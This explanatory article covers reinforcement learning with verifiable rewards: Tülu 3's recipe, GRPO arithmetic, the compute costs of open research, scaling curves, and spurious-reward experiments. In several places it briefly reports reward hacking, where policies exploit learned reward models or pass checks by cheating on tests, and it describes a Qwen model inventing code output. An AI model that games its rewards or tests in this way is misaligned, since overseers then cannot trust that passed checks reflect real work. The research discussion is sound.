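# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as open research outside the large AI laboratories

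## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training a language model on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program checks the attempts, and a learning algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues coined the name in *Tülu 3* (November 2024), a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same kind of training on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), and most developers of language models soon followed.

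### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so it continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 built from that base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The difference comes from post-training, which is all the training that follows the base model.

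Supervised finetuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token, which mostly teaches it the form of a reply. Preference tuning then uses comparisons between whole answers. People, or models standing in for them, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Researchers call the language model the policy in this setting because it acts as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

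Nobody can write a program that scores an explanation of opportunity cost for clarity and completeness, so RLHF needs a learned reward model. Because that model only approximates what people prefer, a policy trained against it for long enough tends to produce answers that score high but have little merit, which researchers call reward hacking. Checking the sum of the prime numbers below 20 doesn't require a learned model, because one line of code can compare an answer with the correct value, 77.

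### A program in place of the reward model

Lambert and colleagues kept the objective of RLHF and changed the source of the reward. Where the reward model stood, they put a verifier, a program that checks the answer. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]\,\big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is an answer generated by the policy $\pi_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the answers the policy would generate. The verifier's reward, $v(x,y)$, is a constant $\alpha$ for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Ai2 set $\alpha$ to 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it further.

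The rest of the formula is a penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy's. It is zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. At 0.05, the value for the final 8-billion-parameter model, a divergence of 20 subtracts one point, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

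The penalty is needed because the verifier rewards only what it checks, so a model could get better at arithmetic and worse at everything else without losing any reward. In Ai2's experiments, a lower $\beta$ let the model drift further, and its average score over a broad set of tests typically fell as it drifted. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's, but this made the results noisier, and training with the verifier alone gave better results on the arithmetic test.

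### The Tülu 3 recipe and its results

Ai2 trained its models in three stages, starting from Llama 3.1 base models. (The report counts the data curation beforehand as a fourth.) The first stage was supervised finetuning on about 939,000 prompts. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The third was RLVR.

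The RLVR stage used 29,946 prompts of three kinds. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, supplied 7,473, and the verifier compared the final number in each response with the answer key. Another 7,500 came from MATH, a set of competition problems, with a more lenient procedure for finding and matching the answer. The other half were 14,973 non-mathematical prompts, each combining an ordinary request with a checkable instruction, such as to write a fixed number of paragraphs. Each type of instruction had its own checking function.

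The scores below, in percent, compare each model just before and just after the RLVR stage. IFEval tests how well a model follows checkable instructions, and model sizes are in billions of parameters. The full test suite differed slightly for the largest model, so its average is not comparable with the other two.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
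| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Average of full suite | 64.7 → 65.1 | 76.2 → 76.2 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

The 8B model improved on all three targeted tests. The 70B model's gains were below one point, and its GSM8K score did not change, probably because it was already near the maximum score. Preference tuning had raised the 8B average by 4.1 points, ten times what RLVR then added. Ai2 also chose the final 8B model from many saved versions by its scores on MATH and IFEval, which slightly inflates the method's results on those two tests. The safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5 during the RLVR stage.

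Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that RLVR raised the 405B model's MATH score by 7.4 points in only 75 updates, before the team ran out of compute. Ai2 took this as a sign that RLVR helps larger models more. But the runs are only roughly comparable, because the 405B model trained on the MATH problems alone, while the smaller models trained on the full mixture. Preference tuning had also just lowered the 405B model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, so nearly half of the gain made up for that drop.

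### How GRPO turns marks into updates

An algorithm uses the verifier's marks to update the model's parameters. Ai2 used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. PPO trains another network, the value model, to estimate how much reward an answer will bring, and reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the estimate. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of compute. Ai2 got its best results when the value model started as a copy of a learned reward model, so its best setup still used the kind of model that the verifier was meant to replace.

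Most later work on RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to get rid of the value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average mark as the yardstick. Take the question about the primes below 20 and a group of eight answers:

1. The policy writes eight answers. Two arrive at 77 and six do not.
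2. The verifier gives the two a reward of 1 and the six a reward of 0.
3. The algorithm computes the mean reward, 0.25, and the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
4. It gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.
5. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of the correct answers become more probable and those of the wrong answers less so, in proportion to the advantage.

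Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces any mistakes in a correct answer and makes the sound steps in a wrong answer less likely. The method relies on many samples to average this out.

The size of the reward cancels out, so a reward of 10 would give the same advantages as a reward of 1. A correct answer's advantage depends on how rare correct answers are in the group. If only one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* lists two common remedies. Developers either drop such groups and refill the batch with others, or select in advance the problems that the starting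 model solves roughly 20 to 80 percent of the time. Both remedies require a starting model that already succeeds occasionally.

GRPO takes over from PPO a limit on how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Generating answers is slow, so developers often make several updates from a single batch. DeepSeek, for instance, generated 8,192 answers at a time for R1-Zero, a first version of its reasoning model, and split them into 16 portions with one update each. By the last portion, the policy under training is no longer quite the policy that wrote the answers. GRPO tracks the gap with a probability ratio,

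$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i|x)}$$

which compares the probability of answer $y_i$ under the current policy with its probability under the policy that wrote it. The quantity to maximize, for each answer with advantage $A_i$, is

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range. An average over the group follows, minus the same kind of KL penalty as before, though many developers now set the penalty to zero for mathematics.

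Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the value Ai2 used in PPO. At the first update the ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. As a correct answer with advantage +1.73 becomes more probable, its term grows until the ratio reaches 1.2, then stays at 2.08 and no longer raises the answer's probability. The term for a wrong answer stops lowering its probability once the ratio falls to 0.8. Because the formula takes the minimum, clipping limits changes in only one direction for each answer. If an update makes a wrong answer more probable, its term is not clipped and the correction applies in full.

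*DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio to each token separately, and the same percentage limit affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 never reaches it, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. The upper limit therefore restricts increases for unlikely tokens while allowing likely ones to become nearly certain. Some developers have raised it so that rare but useful steps can become more common. DeepSeek went much further and set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, after finding that low values cut off the learning signal for a significant number of tokens.

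### What counts as verifiable

Lambert recalls in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that Ai2 first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" is the broader term, because a program can sometimes check an answer without having a correct one to compare it with. How much the check establishes varies considerably by task.

Numeric answers are the simplest to check. The model puts its result in a marked box, and a program extracts it with a short search pattern and compares it with the correct answer. The program checks only the result, so a lucky guess earns the full reward even if the reasoning is wrong. A correct result can also be marked wrong if it is written in an unexpected notation, so Ai2 needed a lenient matching procedure for MATH.

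Unit tests are small programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Any working program passes, so there is no single right answer to store. In Lambert's example, a function for the Fibonacci numbers must return 0 for the zeroth number, 1 for the first and 55 for the tenth. Passing these three tests does not prove the function correct, because a program that only listed those three values would also pass.

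A word limit is easier to check than either, because a program can count words without error. But the check covers almost nothing the user cares about, since a two-hundred-word answer can meet a two-hundred-word limit and still be nonsense. The quality of the rest of the answer depends on the KL penalty and the other training stages around RLVR.

Rewards for an essay that another language model marks against a rubric are a borderline case, which Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) call "semi-verifiable" in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. A rubric lists criteria with positive or negative weights, and the judging model decides which ones the answer meets. The reward is the sum of the weights of those criteria divided by the sum of all the positive weights in the rubric. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a clear thesis, 3 for a reply to the main objection and −4 for an invented quotation.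 An essay with a clear thesis and an invented quotation, but no reply to the objection, scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125.

The arithmetic is exact, but it is applied to a judge's opinions. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions using a range of judges, and measured how often each judge agreed with the strongest models available. The judges that agreed most often did not reliably produce the best-trained models, and some cheap judges did very well. Very weak judges could do harm, and one left the smallest model well below its starting score on a medical test.

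A judging model differs from the other three cases because its standard is in its parameters, as a reward model's is, and people can discover it only by trying answers out. Anyone can read a unit test and see what it accepts. Repeatability isn't the difference, since a judging model can also return the same verdict every time. With rubric rewards, people can read the criteria but not how the marking applies them, and strictly speaking these rewards fall outside RLVR. The term has been used more loosely from the beginning. In his launch post for *Tülu 3*, Lambert already planned to "experiment with learned verifiers".

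### The name and the idea

Several groups had trained language models by rewarding correct answers before the term RLVR was in use. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They finetuned the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeated the cycle. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, their 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that had been trained to answer directly. They also showed that the procedure approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike GRPO, it discards wrong answers instead of making them less probable. The model also can't learn from problems it fails to solve, much as in GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong. To address this, they gave the model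 the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there.

*DeepSeekMath*, from February 2024, is a less direct ancestor than its shared algorithm, GRPO, suggests, because its rewards came from a learned reward model. DeepSeek used rules for judging correctness only to produce that reward model's training data. With 64 sampled answers for each question, the training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%. The algorithm and the source of the reward are separate choices, and Tülu 3 used PPO with rewards from a program. VinePPO, also from 2024, is a closer forerunner because it used right-or-wrong rewards on GSM8K and MATH. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge such work on mathematics. They added a range of checkable tasks, inside a recipe for a general assistant that had to keep its other abilities.

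Others arrived at similar methods without using the name. The reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used fixed rules to grade mathematics answers, test cases to grade code, and a learned reward model for other requests. Lambert names OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models trained successfully in this way.

In Tülu 3, RLVR was a short last stage for a model that was already an assistant. *DeepSeek-R1* gave it a much larger role. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from the V3 base model, skipped supervised finetuning and ran 10,400 updates of GRPO, each using 32 questions with 16 answers apiece. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to placing the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs, and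 because retraining them takes compute. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for secondary-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not part of the reward.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in more stages. It first finetuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It then finetuned the model again and ran a second reinforcement learning stage, in which programs scored the reasoning tasks and learned reward models scored other answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates because it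 had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Such mixtures are now normal, and in the 2026 lecture Lambert calls the clean line between RLHF and RLVR "pedagogical" and rare in practice.

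## Why outside researchers took it up, and where compute stops them

Small groups began publishing their own models trained with RLVR within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025. Lambert gave most of the reasons the method suited these groups in two posts for the newsletter Interconnects, one written shortly before the release and one shortly after.

### Lambert's case

Lambert's *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* (Interconnects, December 2024) responded to a new OpenAI service in which customers would upload problems with correct answers and define a grader, and OpenAI would train one of its models to score well on it. Lambert took this as a sign that in reinforcement learning for language models "the human feedback piece is not always necessary". Groups that cannot afford thousands of human comparisons can then work without them and without the reward model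 trained on them. They still need correct answers, though perhaps not many. Ai2 had run hundreds of thousands of attempts on sets of a few thousand prompts without overfitting, and OpenAI told customers that "dozens" of examples could be enough. Lambert attributed this to strong base models, which already have slight ability in many fields.

The same post says that open versions of the service "already 'exist'". Ai2 had published its RLVR code, called Open Instruct, and Lambert considered its data format and type of optimizer identical to OpenAI's. This was partly a guess because OpenAI had given few technical details. Lambert also conceded that open researchers had not yet worked out which model to start from and which data to use.

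In February 2025, in Interconnects' *An unexpected RL Renaissance*, Lambert listed four sets of public tools people were already using to train reasoning models: TRL, OpenRLHF, veRL and Open Instruct. Two years earlier, open groups trying to copy ChatGPT had mostly stopped at supervised finetuning because they lacked the tools and datasets for RLHF. Now, Lambert wrote, "open-source tooling for RLHF exists and is stable", and there was "just so much low-hanging fruit for improving models with RL."

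### What a run costs

Researchers measure compute in GPU-hours, each an hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip on which most language models train. Pan, Zhang and colleagues carried out the best-known cheap run, *TinyZero*, in January 2025. They applied R1-Zero's training method to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and published instructions for training a 3-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. The Independent put the cost at under $30, but its headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, overstates the result, because the team reproduced the training method on a single puzzle.

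*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) reports its costs in enough detail to check. The team rented two L40S GPUs at about $1 per GPU-hour and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose best version came at step 450. Training to that step cost $8 for 8 GPU-hours, which is 4 hours on two GPUs, or 32 seconds per step. Testing took one more GPU-hour, bringing the total to $9. The model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, up from 7 before this training.

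The advertised cost of $9 applies only to someone who already knows to keep the version saved at step 450. Finding that out meant finishing the run and testing every saved version, which cost $31. All the experiments together, including those with other datasets and settings, cost $526. This is 58 times the advertised figure, though a student could still afford it.

DeepSeek had also done much of the work already when it made the starting model by distillation, which here means training a small model to imitate R1's written reasoning. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) began from the same model for DeepScaleR and used 3,800 hours on A100 GPUs, which cost $4,500. They estimated that copying R1's set-up directly would take at least 70,000 hours even for a model this small, or about $83,000 at the same rate. They avoided that cost by starting from the distilled model and by keeping the limit on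 answer length low at first, then raising it to 16,000 tokens at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They worked on a small budget and used no distillation step during training. They compared three rewards: full credit for an exact match and none otherwise, partial credit for overlapping words, and partial credit with a minimum of 0.1 for a properly formatted answer. The best run raised the average share of exact matches from 9.2% to 35.2%. A full run cost $120 to $140 on four GPUs.

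| Run | Model | Hardware | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero (2025) | 3B | 2 GPUs | at most 12–30 (estimate) | under $30 |
| Tina (2025) | 1.5B, distilled | 2 L40S | 8 | $8, plus $1 for testing |
| DeepScaleR (2025) | 1.5B, distilled | A100s | 3,800 | $4,500 |
| Jayadas and colleagues (2026) | 0.8B | 4 RTX PRO 6000 | 63–74 (estimate) | $120 to $140 |

The estimates divide the price by an hourly rate. For the 2026 run, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of $1.89 for that GPU in April 2026, which implies 16 to 19 hours on the four GPUs. For TinyZero, the rates range from Tina's $1 to the $2.49 that the Akgül paper gives for an H100, a common data-center GPU.

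Training costs rise quickly with model size. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a figure of about 152 GPU-hours for an ordinary GRPO run on a 7B model, or 19 hours on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. Akgül and colleagues estimated that training Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project, cost $1,200 for the 1.5B model, $6,300 for the 7B and $103,000 for the 32B. The largest model has about 21 times as many parameters as the smallest and cost about 86 times as much to train.

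A research project also needs many runs. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) used about 10,000 GPU-hours in total, although a single run on a 4B model took 200 to 250. About 3,500 of the total went to pilots, software development and runs that were not included in the final results. At the H100 price, the whole project would cost about $25,000. A single RLVR run on a small model is therefore cheap, but the series of experiments behind a paper is much less so.

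### Low-rank finetuning, rented training and Olmo 3

Tina was so cheap partly because Wang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original parameters alone. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, and together they hold about 262,000, one sixty-fourth as many. Training needs extra memory for every number it adjusts, so the saving lets a model fit on fewer GPUs. Generating the answers costs as much as before, because the whole model still has to run.

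RLVR can work by training only a very small addition to a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an 8B model to 91% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K by training 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total. Supervised finetuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Akgül and colleagues dropped reinforcement learning altogether. They sampled and checked answers from the base model once, kept 50 problems with both right and wrong answers, and trained a LoRA addition at the points where the model had been uncertain. For $4 to $25, they came close to the scores of many models trained with full reinforcement learning, and sometimes passed them. Such results make experiments cheaper, but they also raise the question of how much of the RLVR procedure easier tasks need.

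Researchers can also pay a service to run the training for them. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, does this on its own GPUs, while the customer supplies the data and keeps the resulting weights. Lambert discussed it in mid-2026 with Finbarr Timbers, a colleague from Ai2, in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Timbers thought such services made more sense for academics than renting a cluster, which is very expensive for anyone who cannot keep it busy all the time. A provider can spread the cost of its machines over many customers. LoRA suits this arrangement because several customers can share one copy of a base model while each trains their own small addition.

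Researchers who can afford the training may still not know what their starting model has already learned. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, helps because Ai2 published its training data, code and recipe along with the weights. Lambert (2025), in *Olmo 3 Think*, calls the reasoning version a "Fully Open Reasoning Model". Researchers can also start from intermediate versions. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), which tests a new way of estimating the reward an answer will bring, starts from the 7B version that Ai2 saved just before its RLVR stage. The training took six days on four H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,400 at the April 2026 price. In a project like this, researchers can change only the last stage and look up how the model was trained before it. The record has one gap, because much of Olmo 3's supervised finetuning data consists of answers from Qwen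 and DeepSeek models, whose developers have not published their own training data.

### How results change with compute

The main objection to small experiments is that their results may not hold in large ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tested this at Meta in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. One run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek had used for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero. The study would cost about a million dollars even at the H100 price, and the team used newer GPUs.

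They found that accuracy on problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent and $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the accuracy the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For a run with $R_0=0.2$, $A=0.6$, $B=1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=1{,}000$ GPU-hours, the fraction at 1,000 hours is 0.4 / 2, so accuracy is 0.40. At 4,000 hours the fraction is 0.4 / 1.25, so accuracy is 0.52. Another fourfold increase, to 16,000 hours, raises accuracy only to 0.58.

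A method can lead early and fall behind later because how fast its score rises doesn't determine how high it can go. Suppose a rival method has a ceiling of 0.5 but climbs halfway from its starting score to that ceiling in 500 hours. At that point it leads by 0.35 to 0.33. The two are level at 1,000 hours, and at 4,000 the rival trails by 0.47 to 0.52. A group that can run only 500 hours would wrongly report that the rival is better.

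Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals. Small batches did better at first, but large batches overtook them and reached a higher ceiling. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early training but raised the final result. By contrast, several popular adjustments, such as different ways of scaling the advantages, mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling.

A team can also use the curve to save compute, by running each method for a while, fitting the curve to the results, and giving a long run only to the method with the best predicted ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and its extension closely matched the second 50,000. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so smaller differences between methods mean little.

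This shortcut still costs up to $10,000 per method at the H100 price, because the team's first comparisons ran for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The team left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run out of its fits because the early results made them unstable. These figures are for an 8B model writing long answers. A smaller model may need fewer GPU-hours to reach the same point on its curve, but Tina's 8 GPU-hours are far below even the 1,500 that the team left out.

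The Wikipedia search experiment shows how this can affect a careful small study. Jayadas and colleagues trained with each reward three times, and the exact-match reward was the worst of the three after 180 steps every time. Their compute grant let them continue only one run per reward to about 310 steps. In those longer runs, the exact-match reward recovered to 31.8%, above partial credit with a minimum (30.9%) but still below plain partial credit (35.2%). One set of runs can't establish that the ranking changes with longer training, but it does make the ranking at 180 steps less certain.

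Lambert's reaction to the Meta study, in Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), qualifies his earlier optimism about tools. He said academics found such work hard to copy because they lacked stable training set-ups and compute for experiments. Public software had worked well enough for small runs in February, but it became much more ready for large ones only over the summer. Better software can also get more out of the same compute. In a simple set-up, GPUs that finish early sit idle until the longest answer in the batch is done. Newer systems give them new problems immediately and update the model while answers are still in progress, which Lambert credited with at least a fourfold gain in throughput. Open Instruct already had both features.

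Compute is harder for outside researchers to obtain. Lambert noted that the study used one set of mathematics problems and gave no guidance on choosing a base model. That choice matters a great deal, because a larger model in the study surpassed the 8B model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the 8B model used. A group whose GPUs can hold only small models therefore gets less from each GPU hour it pays for.

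### Ross Taylor's criticism

Ross Taylor made a harsher judgment three months before the Meta study. Taylor co-founded Papers with Code, a site that tracked machine learning results, and worked on language models at Meta before starting a company. In his notes for Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI* (2025), he wrote that "most open reasoning research since R1 has been unhelpful" because researchers lacked the compute to see what matters. In the conversation itself, he acknowledged some progress, but little.

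Taylor argued that most papers used weak base models and few training steps, so nobody could tell whether their methods would still work at scale. He trusted simple changes with large gains, such as not penalizing answers cut off by the length limit, and distrusted complicated methods with small gains. He added that reinforcement learning was often the wrong tool for small models, since Qwen's developers had found that it needed 17 times as much compute as distillation.

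Lambert accepted much of this. He agreed that American academics should have more compute, and said that universities were building clusters, but slowly. He also thought that many papers credited a new algorithm with gains that came from formatting or the underlying model. He had worked on one study in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's scores, and he used it to argue for fully open models, whose training data researchers could search for test questions. Open data would address only part of Taylor's complaint, because it can explain a surprising result at small scale without showing whether the method works at large scale.

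Taylor and Lambert disagreed about group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a new variant of GRPO that computes the probability ratio once for a whole answer instead of for each token. Taylor thought it a real advance. Lambert doubted it, arguing that such changes often fix problems specific to one laboratory's system. The Meta study later partly supported both views. In a direct comparison, GSPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a popular token-by-token variant of GRPO. But when Khatri and colleagues replaced the formula in their finished recipe, another of the newer ones, with DAPO's, the ceiling hardly changed. Each test on the finished recipe took 16,000 GPU-hours, so few university groups could have run one.

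Both men saw more room for small groups in evaluation. A good test can influence the work of laboratories with far more compute, and Taylor pointed out that designing one does not require a large cluster. Lambert cited IFBench, an instruction-following test he and his colleagues had just released. When he asked someone at OpenAI to consider it, he learned the company had added it to its own tests the week before.

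### Specialist teachers and the recipes of 2026

In an Interconnects conversation in mid-2026, Lambert, who had recently left Ai2, and Timbers, who was on his last day there, described a growing split between open academic recipes and those of the leading developers. Olmo 3 still followed the three stages of Tülu 3, and Lambert said even this had strained Ai2's organizational capacity. He thought the simple recipe could produce a strong model but had a lower ceiling than the newer ones.

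Several of the newer recipes train many specialists and then combine them. The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the technique, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, with MiMo Flash V2 in January 2026. It works in three steps:

1. The developer trains separate models for fields such as mathematics, coding and search, each with supervised finetuning followed by reinforcement learning.
2. A general model, the student, writes its own answers to problems from all these fields.
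3. The training software sends each answer to the specialist for that field, the teacher, and adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at every token.

The quantity to reduce at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$,

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. If the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.51. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas a teacher supplies a separate correction for each one.

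DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June, each used more than ten teachers. According to Lambert, the main reasons for the change are that training one model on mathematics, code and long tasks at the same time eventually improves one ability at the expense of another, and that separate teams can build specialists in parallel. An institute without enough people to form those teams gains little from the parallel work. Other strong models of 2026, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, had simpler recipes, as far as their developers described them, so it is unclear how much the technique itself contributes. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish comparable detail.

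RLVR remains the way to train many of the specialists, so small studies of a single field are still relevant to that step. Combining the specialists is much harder for outside researchers to study. NVIDIA found that teachers from substantially different training pipelines did not combine well, and suspected the teachers had learned different styles of reasoning. Lambert wanted the company to release its teachers and the half-trained student so outside researchers could study the merging step without paying for everything before it.

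When asked how laboratories divide their compute, Lambert said that much open research had become "kind of boring", because people who get compute are "way more likely to succeed as academics and researchers". He called this "a horrible equilibrium for the world". Timbers was more hopeful about places like Ai2, which he said have to make progress through science because they cannot afford to buy large amounts of data.

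## What a rising reward does and does not show

A rising reward curve does not show that the model learned from the reward, because scores have also risen in experiments with random rewards. Nor does passing the check show that the model did the task, because models sometimes pass by cheating on their tests.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), including Lambert, replaced the correct answers in RLVR with worse and worse signals. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training in mathematics that was then a standard choice for RLVR research. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers per problem, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

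| Reward | Answers that earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those matching the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| One example | Correct answers to a single training problem | +26.0 |
| Wrong | Those matching a wrong majority answer | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | +21.4 |
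| Format | Those with something in the answer box | +13.8 |

These figures come from the paper's June 2025 first version. Two weeks earlier, Lambert's announcement in Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gave different figures, such as 15.8 points for random rewards. The February 2026 revision reports the same gains as the first version for correct and random rewards.

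A random reward, which contains no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. A team that had trained only with correct answers would have attributed the full 29.1-point gain to those answers, but the comparison with random rewards supports attributing only 7.7 points to them.

The gap between good and bad rewards was clearer on unfamiliar problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 15.3 points, and random rewards raised it by 10.2. On the 2025 examination, which appeared after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

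The results also depended on the model family. Ai2's OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct answers. Wrong and random rewards almost never helped Meta's Llama 3 models and often lowered their scores.

### How noise can reinforce a habit

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so 65% of the time, although it could not run code. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, made up the program's output (10.816653826391969, which is right) and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the paper gives two figures, 28% and 35%.

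Training with rewards for wrong answers, random rewards, or rewards for format raised the share of answers containing code to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. When correct answers were rewarded, the share also rose but later fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, so the model may have learned more from that reward than to use code.

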